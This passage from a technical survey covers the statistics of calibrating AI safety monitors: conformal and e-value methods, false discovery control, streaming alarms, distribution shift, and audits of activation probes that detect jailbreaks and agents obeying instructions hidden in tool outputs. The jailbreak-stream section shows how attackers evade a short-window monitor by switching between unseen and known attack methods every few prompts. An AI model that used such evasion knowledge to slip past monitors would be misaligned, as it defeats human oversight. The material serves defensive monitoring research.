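One of these sets S contains exactly the inputs that are truly normal. For that set, the left side is the actual false share and the right side has an expected value of at most q, so the FDR is at most q. Xu and colleagues prove the converse, that every procedure that controls the FDR has this form for some choice of e-values.

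Using the average e-value within S as e_S gives closed e-BH, which always allows at least as many flags as e-BH. Suppose two inputs have e-values of 15 and 5, and q = 10%. The e-BH thresholds are 20 and 10, so e-BH flags neither. Closed e-BH requires checking the three possible non-empty sets of normal inputs. If only the first input is normal, flagging both gives a false share of 1/2, below the limit of 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. If only the second is normal, the false share is 1/2, equal to the limit of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If both are normal, the false share is 1, equal to the limit of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Closed e-BH therefore flags both, although the second e-value is below the 10 needed to flag it on its own.

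A batch of 1,000 inputs has far too many sets to check one by one, but closed e-BH has a shortcut whose running time grows only slightly faster than the square of the batch size.

The same principle improves the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure for p-values. Xu and colleagues compared the original procedure with the improved, closed version on six datasets. On the three with more than 4,000 hypotheses each, the closed version made 5% to 12% more discoveries at an FDR of 5%, and 8% to 22% more at 10%. It still has the same resolution floor. If an input's remaining features all have p-values of 1, the closed version needs as many features at the smallest possible p-value as the original does before it can list any.

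Improving the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure itself took longer, because the e-values Xu and colleagues tried for it added no flags. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) gives a construction that adds flags under PRDS and under a weaker condition. This is relevant to batches screened with one combined score.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values*, show the limits of such improvements. They study versions of closed e-BH in which e_S is a weighted average of the e-values in S. No other procedure that controls the FDR for arbitrary e-values can uniformly improve on any of these versions. Conversely, for any procedure that controls the FDR for arbitrary e-values, some weighted version, possibly with a constant added to the average, does at least as well. An operator who wants more power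 therefore needs better e-values or some knowledge of their dependence. These results do not cover procedures based on p-values or independent e-values.

Randomization can also add flags. One existing method divides all the e-values by the same random number between 0 and 1 before applying e-BH. With one input and α = 5%, it would flag an input with an e-value of 10 half the time. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) calculates how much permitted error this method leaves unused and uses it to add more flags. For every value of the random number, the new procedure flags everything the older one does, and it had more power in every simulation setting. But the decision on a borderline input still depends on chance.

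The same idea also applies to conformal risk control, which limits the expected value of a chosen loss. On an image classification task with 50 calibration examples and an error limit of 15%, the standard method had an average error of 14.2% and gave 10.8 candidate labels per image. Using the rest of the allowed error raised the average to just under 15% and cut the list to 8.9 labels.

### Choosing the error level after seeing the data

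An operator may want to set q after seeing how many inputs a monitor flags, for example because the reviewers have time for 50 cases. Doing this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure invalidates its guarantee. With e-BH, the operator can report the smallest level at which the procedure would have flagged the chosen k inputs or more. If the k-th e-value meets its threshold exactly at that level, the level is

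q̂ = m/(k eₖ).

In the batch of ten, flagging three inputs gives q̂ = 10/(3 × 40) = 8.3%, and flagging a fourth raises it to 20.8%. The e-values must not depend on the level the operator chooses, so all-or-nothing e-values built for α = 5% can't be rebuilt for a different α after the operator has seen the data.

Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, use this approach to select promising candidates, with conformal e-values based on score ratios. The operator can choose any point on the list of possible cutoffs, and the guarantee is

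expected value of (actual false share / q̂) ≤ 1.

The proof is nearly the same as for e-BH. Each false flag adds 1/k to the false share, and dividing 1/k by q̂ gives eₖ/m, which is at most the flagged input's e-value divided by m. The sum of these terms over all normal inputs has an expected value of at most 1, whatever rule the operator used to choose k.

This is ordinary FDR control when q̂ is constant, but when q̂ varies, the FDR can exceed the average q̂. Zhu and Simeone describe the average q̂ as an approximate upper bound on the FDR, with an error that grows with the variation in q̂. Suppose half of all batches report 5% and contain no false flags, while the other half report 20% and have a false share of 40%. The ratio of the false share to the reported level is 0 in the first half and 2 in the second, so it averages 1 and meets the guarantee. But the FDR is 20%, while the average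 reported level is 12.5%.

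## What happens to the error rate when a monitor checks a whole conversation or stream?

Every guarantee so far covers a single input or a single batch. A monitor that checks a conversation turn by turn can raise a false alarm at each turn, so errors accumulate over turns as they do over layers. With a 1% false alarm rate per turn, it would raise at least one false alarm in 39% of harmless 50-turn conversations if the turns were independent.

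The operator could divide the 1% among the turns, as Bonferroni does among layers. The operator would then have to fix a maximum number of turns in advance, and a maximum of 50 would require at least 4,999 calibration inputs. A fiftieth turn also follows far more text than a first turn, so the operator would have to compare each turn with calibration turns at the same position.

### The conversation as the unit

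A simpler remedy treats the whole conversation as one input. Let Tₜ be the combined score at turn t, and let

M = the largest of T₁, T₂, …, up to the last turn.

M is a fixed function of the conversation, so the rank argument applies to it however the turns depend on each other. The operator runs the monitor over n complete harmless conversations and uses the largest score from each as the calibration set. The monitor can raise the alarm as soon as a turn's score exceeds the threshold, without waiting for the conversation to end, because M exceeds the threshold exactly when some turn's score does.

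Here n is the number of conversations, so a hundred conversations of 50 turns supply only 100 calibration points, even though they contain 5,000 scores. A test at 1% therefore needs at least 99 harmless conversations, or 299 for 95% confidence that the threshold in use keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%.

The guarantee averages over conversations of all lengths, and long harmless conversations are flagged more often than short ones. Suppose half of all harmless conversations have 5 turns, half have 50, and the turns are independent. A constant threshold that flags 5% of these conversations overall would flag about 0.9% of the short ones and 9.1% of the long ones. A threshold that rises with the turn number would narrow the gap. The guarantee still holds if the operator fixes the shape of the rise beforehand and uses the calibration conversations only to set its height.

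Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested this design with scores from an external model that judges the text so far. They choose the most sensitive threshold for which

(1 + number of safe calibration sequences that would raise an alarm) / (n + 1)

stays at or below the target, which is the conformal rule for M in other notation. A stricter version gives a calibration-conditional guarantee. They compared both with two versions of *E-valuator* (2025), which estimates how the scores are distributed in successful and failed runs and builds up evidence step by step.

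On conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers, all four monitors kept their false alarms within the target. One version of E-valuator caught the largest number of unsafe conversations, while the single thresholds raised alarms earlier. None of the monitors did very well, because the judging model, Llama Guard, was not trained for this task. In a separate test on mathematical solutions written by Mistral-7B, the other version of E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10%. Schirmer and colleagues do not give a cause, but errors in the estimated distributions are a plausible one, since a sequential test multiplies such errors from step to step.

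Using only the largest score in a conversation discards weak evidence that recurs over many turns. An operator who expects that kind of anomaly can calibrate a different summary of the conversation, such as the highest average score over any five consecutive turns. But every such summary requires a unit that ends, such as a conversation, and traffic to a public service continues indefinitely.

### Multiplying evidence over time

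For an endless stream, the operator can treat each new input as another bet. Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, call e-values sequential if each has an expected value of at most 1 given the ones before it. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes a fraction s of the current wealth on each e-value, so that

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × (1 − s + s eₜ).

The gambler may change s at every step based on earlier results. Under the null hypothesis, the expected wealth is at most 1 whenever the gambler stops, even if the decision to stop depends on everything seen so far. A non-negative process with this property is an e-process.

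Ville's inequality then bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm:

P(Mₜ reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. The expected final wealth is still at most 1. Every stream that crosses the threshold ends with wealth of at least 1/α, so by Markov's inequality at most a fraction α of streams cross. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate for the entire stream at or below 5%, however long it runs.

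A simple e-value for a uniform p-value is 2(1 − p). If half the wealth is staked on each input, a p-value of 0.10 multiplies the wealth by 1.4. Nine such inputs in a row raise it from 1 to 20.7 and trigger an alarm, although none of them would be significant alone. Staking all the wealth each time would trigger the alarm after only six such inputs, but a single p-value of 1 would permanently reduce the wealth to zero.

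### The trap of a fixed calibration set

Conformal p-values from a fixed calibration set do not satisfy the condition for multiplying. The e-value 2(1 − p) is valid on average over calibration sets, but a stream uses the same set at every step. Suppose that set happens to contain slightly too few high scores, so that the p-values of normal inputs average 0.49 instead of 0.50. Each e-value then has an expected value of 1.02, and about one calibration set of 999 in eight is at least this far off. For a single decision the error is negligible. Over a stream it points the same way at every step, and after 250 steps the expected product is

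1.02²⁵⁰ ≈ 141.

Ville's inequality requires this number to be at most 1. Most of the 141 comes from rare streams with enormous wealth, so it does not mean that every stream has raised an alarm by then. But a cautious gambler who stakes 6% each time would still gain about 0.06% per input on average, typically reach 20 after roughly 5,000 normal inputs, and be certain to reach it eventually. This growth comes from a real difference between the calibration sample and the population it was drawn from.

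Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) report this effect on real activations in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*. They multiplied bets on p-values from fixed calibration sets of jailbreak prompts, and the product raised an alarm on about 18.4% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with a nominal error rate of 5%.

One repair adds a safety margin to each p-value to cover the sampling error. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a family of such monitors, which compare every new score with a fixed reference set and incur a penalty for not knowing the true distribution. The penalty can be large. When Qian and colleagues added a margin to their p-values, the bets returned only 78 cents per dollar on average under the null, and the product of those returns never raised a false alarm.

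Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, found an exact repair. The n calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps, and the first new normal score is equally likely to fall into any of them. If Nⱼ of the first t − 1 new scores fell into gap j, the next one falls there with probability

(1 + Nⱼ) / (n + t).

With nine calibration scores, the first new score exceeds all of them with probability 1/10. If it does, the second also exceeds all nine with probability 2/11, because the first result suggests that the calibration scores happened to be low. The gambler bets against these updated probabilities instead of fixed ones, and Ville's bound holds again, averaged over calibration sets.

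A drawback is that the monitor also adapts to real changes. After a lasting change in the stream, the expected payoff of the bet on the t-th new input is multiplied by about (n + 1)/(n + t), where n is the number of calibration inputs. With 999 calibration inputs, the payoff halves by the thousandth new input. Kuang and Xia prove that any fixed calibration size limits the power of every distribution-free method. Observing more of the stream cannot establish whether the stream or the calibration set is unusual.

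### Adding each new input to the comparison set

Online conformal martingales, an older method, avoid this problem by letting the comparison set grow. The monitor ranks each new score among all the scores seen so far, including the calibration scores, and then adds it to the set. If the whole sequence is exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values are exactly uniform and independent.

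*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) explains why. In a random ordering built one item at a time, the t-th item is equally likely to go into any of t places, whatever the order of the earlier items. An unlucky calibration set therefore cannot bias every later step in the same direction, and the monitor can multiply its bets without a correction.

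Anomalies also enter this comparison set, which weakens the signal. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) derive how quickly it fades in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*. Suppose the set holds 1,000 normal scores when the stream changes, and a new score exceeds a normal one 90% of the time. The average p-value drops to 0.10 at the change, then rises to 0.30 after 1,000 more inputs and 0.46 after 9,000. If the set starts empty and the stream is abnormal from the beginning, there is nothing to detect. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) demonstrates this on a classifier. It also reports that, even when some normal data came first, a shift that reduced accuracy by more than 10% was detected in only a small fraction of runs.

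Exchangeability is also a poor assumption for the turns of one conversation. A harmless discussion that becomes steadily more technical may produce rising scores, and the martingale would correctly reject exchangeability even though nothing is wrong. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) raises a related concern about models that keep learning while under observation, because the model itself then produces the scores. The method is better suited to a stream of separate requests, or of finished conversations with one score each.

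The guarantee for a conformal martingale applies only to stopping rules based on its own past p-values. If the operator runs one martingale per layer and stops when their average reaches 20, the stopping time depends on every layer's history, and *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) warns that the combination can lose its validity. The operator can safely combine the raw scores first and run a single martingale, or, with 32 layers, stop only when one layer's martingale reaches 32 × 20 = 640.

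### Thresholds from simulated runs

Ville's threshold of 1/α has to cover every possible e-process, so it is too strict for most. Ding and colleagues replace it with a threshold calibrated on simulated runs:

1. Fix the length T of the stream in advance.
2. Simulate B streams under the null and record the highest wealth that each one reaches.
3. Sort these values and use the one in place (1 − α)(B + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.

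This again means calibrating on whole conversations, but with the highest wealth instead of the highest score. For an online conformal martingale, the operator needs no extra data, because the p-values are independent and uniform under the null and a computer can generate them.

They tried four betting methods. All learn a histogram of past p-values and bet that the pattern will continue. The cautious version keeps its wealth constant until the wealth of a background copy of the bet has risen to 100 times its lowest point. Two others divide their wealth among many possible starting times, one using a shared histogram and the other a separate histogram for each start. The table shows the share of 20,000 fresh null streams, each of 2,000 p-values, that triggered an alarm at the nominal 5% level.

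| Betting method | Typical calibrated threshold | False alarms, calibrated | False alarms, Ville's threshold of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single histogram | 13.1 | 4.70% | 3.06% |
| Cautious | 2.8 | 5.15% | 0.67% |
| Many starts, shared histogram | 14.3 | 4.81% | 3.51% |
| Many starts, separate histograms | 12.9 | 4.98% | 3.20% |

The 5.15% is within simulation error of the target. The gain in power depended on how many changes Ville's threshold missed. In streams of 250 observations with a change halfway through, the calibrated threshold raised the cautious method's detection rate from 50.6% to 77.6%, but raised the others' by less than 3 percentage points. In streams of 2,000, both thresholds detected every change, and the calibrated one did so 2 to 24 observations sooner.

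Ding and colleagues also tested text from a language model, OPT-1.3B, where the task was to detect a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. With 4,999 simulated runs, the thresholds for three existing e-processes were between 9.4 and 9.9. On 700-token texts without a watermark, false alarm rates ranged from 3.0% to 6.0%, compared with 1.0% to 3.2% under Ville's threshold. Each rate was measured on 500 texts, so 6.0% is compatible with a true rate of 5%. Watermark detection is an easy case for this approach because the secret key makes the null distribution known exactly, whereas an anomaly monitor has to rely on exchangeability to establish it.

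The calibrated threshold applies only up to the chosen length T, so a monitor that runs longer has no guarantee. Within that length, simulation can also account for the sampling error from reusing one calibration set. If every simulated run draws its own n random calibration scores as well as its T new ones, its highest wealth reflects this shared error, and the rank argument gives the correct error rate averaged over calibration sets.

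### When the flags keep coming

The methods above are designed to raise a single alarm. An operator who screens a stream of conversations wants to flag many of them, decide on each immediately, and limit the share of false flags at every point in time. This is online false discovery rate (FDR) control, which *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews and extends.

To keep the FDR at or below a target q, most methods test each input t at its own level αₜ, which they choose from earlier results. For example, LORD++ keeps the sum of all levels so far, divided by the number of flags so far, at or below q. Each flag therefore allows higher levels in later tests. The guarantee requires p-values that are independent or PRDS.

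The method e-LOND works under any dependence. It flags input t if its e-value is at least 1/αₜ, where

αₜ = q × γₜ × (1 + number of earlier flags),

and the weights γₜ are fixed in advance and add up to 1. Once input t has a flag, the total number of flags is at least 1 plus the earlier ones, so a false flag at t adds at most q γₜ eₜ to the false share. The expected value of eₜ is at most 1, and the sum over all inputs is at most q.

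To keep this guarantee, e-LOND needs strong evidence before it flags a conversation. With q = 10% and equal weights over 1,000 conversations, the first flag requires an e-value of 10,000, which a conformal e-value can reach only with at least 9,999 calibration conversations. After nine flags, the requirement falls to 1,000. Zhang and colleagues propose e-LORD, which sets each level as a share of the remaining error budget and can adapt to what it has found, but it requires every e-value to be valid given the past decisions. Conformal e-values from one fixed calibration set fail that condition for the same reason that their product fails, so the guarantee holds for them with e-LOND but not with e-LORD.

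### Persist-3 and streams of jailbreak prompts

Persist-3, the monitor that Qian and colleagues built, reads a stream of jailbreak prompts and looks for the moment when an attacker switches to a method the defenders have never seen. The null hypothesis is that the recent prompts all come from one of K known attack sources. For each prompt, the monitor works as follows:

1. It takes the target model's activations before the model answers and reduces them to at most 32 numbers.
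2. For each known source, it computes a squared Mahalanobis distance and a conformal p-value against held-out prompts from that source.
3. For each source, it averages −ln p over the last ten prompts. A high average means that this source explains them badly.
4. It takes the smallest of the K averages, which belongs to the source that fits best.
5. It raises an alarm when this minimum has been at or above a threshold τ three times in a row.

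Bonferroni would be wrong in step 4 because a prompt is normal if it fits any one of the known sources, just as an image earlier only had to fit one class. It would raise an alarm on a prompt from source A merely because the prompt fits source B badly.

Averaging before taking the minimum requires a single source to fit the whole window. This improved detection slightly (45.2%, compared with 40.0% for the reverse order), but a switch between two known sources can cause a false alarm because neither fits a mixed window. The risk is brief because each decision depends on only the last 12 prompts. In one test, 507 of 10,640 such switches led to an alarm, always within 11 prompts.

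For a fixed time t at which the last 12 prompts all come from one known source, Qian and colleagues prove that

P(alarm condition holds at t) ≤ exp(−22 (τ − μ)² / (ln(n + 1))²),

where n is the number of calibration prompts for that source and μ is the average of −ln p for its own prompts, provided τ is above μ. For exactly uniform p-values μ is 1. With their main threshold of 2.556 and 99 calibration prompts, the bound is about 8%. With 999 it rises to 33%, because the proof uses only the range of −ln p, which grows with n.

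The theorem bounds the false-alarm rate at one moment. Adding up its bounds over 1,000 prompts gives far more than 100%, so the evidence on false alarms per stream is experimental. In the main test, Persist-3 raised no false alarms in 1,835 streams from a single known source. In a follow-up with fixed thresholds, its false-alarm rate grew from 0.05% for streams of 40 prompts to 1.0% for streams of 1,000.

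The main test used eleven attack methods and four language models, with one method at a time held out as the unseen source. The attacker switched to it halfway through a stream of 1,000 prompts. Persist-3 detected the switch in 45.8% of streams. A method called SR-DKW, which adds a safety margin to the same p-values and accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%. It too raised no false alarms on single-source streams in this test. Restricting SR-DKW to the last ten prompts cut its detection rate to 37.7%, so much of its advantage comes from using the whole stream.

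That memory raises the false-alarm rate when the stream is longer than those used for calibration. In the follow-up, SR-DKW's rate rose from zero at 40 prompts to 14.8% at 1,000. Neither method has a proven false-alarm rate for a whole stream at the thresholds used, and an operator would have to set either method's threshold on streams as long as those it will monitor.

Detection closely tracked how far an unseen method lay from the nearest known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods. In a replay of recorded attacks on Llama-2-7B, adding Persist-3 to an existing guardrail raised the share of successful attacks intercepted from 39.7% to 47.1%, and SR-DKW raised it to 49.7%. These figures assume that escalating a prompt stops the harmful answer. The streams contained only attack prompts, so a system that handles ordinary traffic would need to filter it out before the monitor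 or include it among the known sources.

An attacker can also exploit the short window. When Qian and colleagues switched between an unseen method and a known one every 12 prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm in 45% of the unseen segments. When they switched every three prompts, this fell to 8%, though Persist-3 still raised an alarm at some point in 61% of the streams.

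## What is left of the guarantee when deployed inputs differ from the calibration inputs?

The guarantees so far assume that a new normal input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs. Operators usually collect those inputs before launch, and normal traffic then changes as users bring new topics and languages, developers connect new tools, and the provider updates the model. These harmless changes can push the false-alarm rate far above its target, and collecting more calibration data from the old traffic does not bring it back down.

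### How far harmless changes move the rate

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how a change in inputs affects MTK, a jailbreak detector that combines evidence from many layers. At each layer, MTK finds a prompt's nearest neighbours among 1,600 stored prompts, half benign and half malicious, and records how the two kinds interleave, then turns these records into one score. The researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of prompts like those in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied it to harmless prompts that real users had typed into a chatbot. MTK flagged 23.6% of these on Llama-2, 11.6% on Llama-3, 27.2% on Mistral and 25.2% on Vicuna. With 200 calibration prompts, the true rate on Dolly-like prompts varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points, so an unlucky calibration set cannot explain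 these figures.

The rate can also fall. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) sets the threshold of an activation probe so that 10% of positions in ordinary text exceed it. The rate held on fresh text from the same collection but was 12.7% on chat instructions and 3.8% on answers full of numbers. A lower rate means the threshold is stricter than the operator intended, which usually reduces power.

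Monitors that read text have the same problem. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a guardrail based on text similarity raised no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models. If those replies were independent, Wilks' formula would give 95% confidence that each model's true false-alarm rate was below 1.6%. After the request templates and source formats changed, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes also have trouble with long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

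An update to the model changes the activations even if the traffic stays the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two language models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the old probes on the new activations. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the weights, did so in 43%. Probes retrained on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the activations still contained most of the information, but in a different direction.

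### Why many layers move together

Duan found that fine-tuning damaged probes at most of the depths tested. Changes in the deployed inputs are likely to affect many layers too. If Swahili text alters the activations at layer 3, the residual stream carries the change to every later layer.

Agreement between layers is easy to misread when deployed inputs differ from the calibration inputs. Suppose all 32 layers give an input a p-value of 0.01 or less. If the layers were independent, the probability of this for a normal input would be at most 10⁻⁶⁴. But if 0.5% of normal inputs are in a new language that disturbs every layer this much, each of those inputs gets 32 small p-values from a single harmless cause. Requiring more layers to agree before raising an alarm would not filter out these inputs, because all 32 layers already agree.

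Bonferroni and the other merging rules that hold under any dependence between p-values do not solve this either, because they still require each layer's p-value to be valid for the deployed inputs. A shift can invalidate all 32 p-values at once.

### Two bounds on the false-alarm rate

How much the false-alarm rate can rise depends on how far the distribution of normal inputs has shifted. Call this distribution P at calibration and Q in deployment. After calibration, the monitor flags a fixed set A of inputs, so its false-alarm rate was P(A) at calibration and is Q(A) in deployment.

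Suppose no event is more than c times as likely in deployment as in calibration, so that Q(E) ≤ c P(E) for every event E. The set A is one such event, so Q(A) ≤ c P(A). The average of P(A) over calibration sets is at most α, and therefore

false-alarm rate in deployment ≤ cα.

The other bound uses the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between Q(E) and P(E) over all events E. Since Q(A) can exceed P(A) by at most d,

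false-alarm rate in deployment ≤ α + d.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same limit for prediction sets. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) presents a conformal method that assumes the ratio between the two distributions is bounded, the same kind of assumption as in the first bound.

Suppose a monitor has α = 1%, and computer code grows from 2% to 6% of normal traffic while the distributions within code and within prose stay the same. Then c is 3 and d is 4%, so the bounds on the false-alarm rate are 3% and 5%. The rate can reach 3% if all the original false alarms were on code, because the monitor was then flagging half of the code, and half of 6% is 3%.

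Suppose instead that 5% of normal traffic is in a language absent from the calibration set. No finite c exists, because those inputs had probability zero during calibration. But d is 5%, so the false-alarm rate is at most 6%. The monitor that Feng and colleagues tested flagged 98.4% of Swahili inputs. If this monitor flagged the same share of inputs in the new language, its overall false-alarm rate would be 5.9%, just under the bound.

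If a share ε of normal traffic is entirely new and the rest satisfies the first condition, the false-alarm rate is at most cα + ε.

An operator can compensate for c by lowering the monitor's nominal level, but not for d. With c = 3, running the monitor at 0.33% keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, but the smallest usable calibration set grows from 99 inputs to 299. With d = 5%, the bound is still about 5% even when the nominal level is close to zero.

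The first bound also applies to e-values. An e-value is never negative, so its expected value grows by at most a factor of c, and e-BH keeps the false discovery rate at or below cq. The second bound is of little use for e-values. A conformal e-value can be as large as n + 1, so even a small share of new inputs can raise its expected value a lot.

Both bounds concern normal inputs only. Inputs designed to look normal reduce power, which none of these guarantees covers.

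### Only the final score has to be stable

The total variation distance between whole inputs, or between all their activations, is often too large to give a useful bound. If the provider adds a new system prompt, for example, there may be no deployed activation vector that could have come from the calibration traffic. Then d = 1 and the upper bound on the rate is 101%, which excludes nothing.

The monitor raises an alarm exactly when its combined score T exceeds a threshold. Every event about T is also an event about the input, so the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions of T is at most the distance between the input distributions, and it may be far smaller. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove their bound in this stronger form in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. They point out that a one-dimensional score ignores any change in features that do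 not affect it. All 32 layers can therefore shift without weakening the guarantee if the distribution of T stays the same. With Bonferroni, only the distribution of the smallest layer p-value has to stay the same.

Only events of the form "T exceeds t" matter here, so we can replace d in the bound with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, over all such events, between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. In one example from *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026), a bound based on total variation guarantees nothing, while one based on Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances still supports 90% coverage in large samples.

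An operator rarely knows any of these distances. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* notes that estimating total variation is impractical without knowing the densities. The operator can more easily measure the false-alarm rate directly, by running the monitor on deployed inputs that somebody has confirmed to be normal. If the true rate is 1%, the monitor should flag about 10 of 1,000 such inputs, with a standard deviation of about 3.

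### An audit of four activation monitors

In October 2026, Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether activation monitors with good AUROC values also work at a fixed false-alarm budget. The monitors were probes trained on labelled examples, so they are not anomaly detectors in the strict sense, but setting their thresholds raises the same problems. The audit covered four tasks:

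- recognizing high-stakes inputs, using the Models Under Pressure data;
- predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it writes anything;
- predicting whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, using the AgentDojo test environment;
- predicting whether a browser agent will fail its task, using ST-WebAgentBench.

Gao used the Beta law to set each threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate would stay within a budget of 5% or 10%. The table shows results for the monitors that used only activations.

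| Task | Calibration units | AUROC | Caught, 5% budget | False alarms, 5% budget | Caught, 10% budget | False alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.945 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 71.9% | 1.8% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| Hidden instructions | 100 | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| Browser tasks | 23 | 0.874 | abstained | abstained | abstained | abstained |

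On high-stakes inputs, adding a text-based classifier to the activations raised the AUROC to 0.957 and the share caught to 64.2% at the first budget and 74.2% at the second. On refusals, it raised only the share caught at the second budget, to 78.2%. Gao had decided in advance to require 80% at both budgets, and no monitor met that requirement.

Part of the shortfall comes from small calibration sets. With 69 units, the only threshold that meets a 5% budget with 95% confidence is the highest calibration score, which has an average false-alarm rate of 1/70, or 1.4%. The monitor for high-stakes inputs therefore used less than a third of its budget. Refusals had far more calibration units, so the 5% result there mainly reflects overlap between the two groups' scores.

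On the hidden-instructions task, a monitor with a high AUROC detected little at a strict threshold. A second version of the activation monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 when Gao ranked individual attempts. At the 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the hidden instructions, and at 10% it caught four. Each case consisted of up to ten attempts at the same task, and the monitor had to keep false alarms low over all of them together, which is harder than ranking single attempts.

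### Was the 18.7% bad luck?

For the hidden-instructions monitor, the threshold at the 10% budget was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores. Without a shift, the monitor's average false-alarm rate would be 5/101, or about 5%, which is about 4 of the 75 test cases that contained a safe attempt. It raised false alarms in 14 of those cases. Using the Beta-Binomial distribution, Gao calculated that the probability of 14 or more false alarms without a shift is 0.0017, and concluded that the calibration and test cases came from different distributions.

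This is good evidence, although 0.0017 is probably too small. The calculation treats the cases as independent, but Gao kept cases from the same user task together when splitting the data. If such cases tend to raise false alarms together, large counts are more likely than calculated. A method can also raise too many false alarms without a shift, as Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting did when its calibration and test inputs came from the same pool.

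The text-based monitor for the same task raised false alarms in 15 of the 75 cases, so the difference was not specific to activations. At the 5% budget, the activation monitor's threshold was the second-highest calibration score, and none of the 75 cases exceeded it. Its 14 false alarms therefore all fell in the narrow range between the fifth-highest and second-highest calibration scores. Testing only at the 5% budget would not have revealed the difference.

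### Twenty-three calibration units

In the browser task, many runs shared a template, so Gao counted templates instead of runs or browser steps, which left 23 independent calibration units. A guarantee at 95% confidence needs at least 29 units for a 10% false-alarm budget and 59 for a 5% budget, so the monitor had to abstain. It therefore raised no alarms, and Gao does not count its false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

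The monitor narrowly missed the 10% requirement. If its threshold had been the highest of the 23 scores, the true rate would have exceeded 10% for 8.9% (0.9²³) of calibration sets, and the rule allowed only 5%. That threshold would have met a marginal guarantee even at the 5% level, since 1/24 is 4.2%.

Gao did not choose the four tasks at random, so the audit cannot show how often activation monitors fail. The monitors for the two agent tasks also read only one layer. Combining layers might have improved detection, but it would not have removed the need for 29 independent templates.

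### Weighting the calibration inputs

If the operator knows how the traffic has changed, weights can correct for it. Let w(x) be the density ratio, which is how many times as likely a normal input x is in deployment as in calibration. For a new input x with score s, the weighted conformal p-value is

p = [w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over calibration inputs with sᵢ ≥ s] / [w(x) + sum of all w(xᵢ)].

With equal weights, the weighted conformal p-value is the same as the ordinary one. To see why the weighted version is valid, suppose we know the n + 1 inputs but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, each input's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight. The p-value adds up these probabilities for all inputs that score at least as high as the new one, so it is at most α with probability at most α.

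Suppose the two highest of the ten calibration scores used earlier, 70 and 75, belong to computer code. If code makes up 20% of normal inputs at calibration and 60% in deployment, each code input has a weight of 3 and every other input a weight of 0.5. A new piece of code that scores 71 gets p = (3 + 3)/(3 + 10) = 0.46, compared with 0.18 without the weights. The p-value is higher because high-scoring code inputs are more common in deployment.

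The correction reduces the amount of usable data. A piece of code that scores 900 still gets p = 3/13 = 0.23, whereas the unweighted floor is 0.09. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²),

which is 10²/20 = 5 here. The ten calibration inputs are worth about as much as five equally weighted ones.

The guarantee also depends on the following assumptions:

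- The calibration set covers every kind of normal input that occurs in deployment. No weight can make up for a language that is missing.
- What counts as normal has not changed, only how often each kind of normal input occurs.
- The weights are correct. In practice, operators estimate them by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployed ones, and the guarantee is then only as good as the estimate.

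Weighting also complicates screening a batch of inputs. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the inputs' weighted p-values need not be PRDS, so the usual proof that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate no longer applies. Weighted conformalized selection, a separate procedure, restores that guarantee if the weights are correct.

### What weighting costs with few calibration inputs

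Hennhöfer and Preisach (March 2026) tested these methods in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* on nine standard anomaly-detection datasets, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. On a breast-tumour dataset with 178 calibration inputs, they detected 28% of the anomalies using unweighted p-values and none using weighted ones. On satellite data with more than 2,000 calibration inputs, weighting lowered the share detected only from 25.9% to 24.9%.

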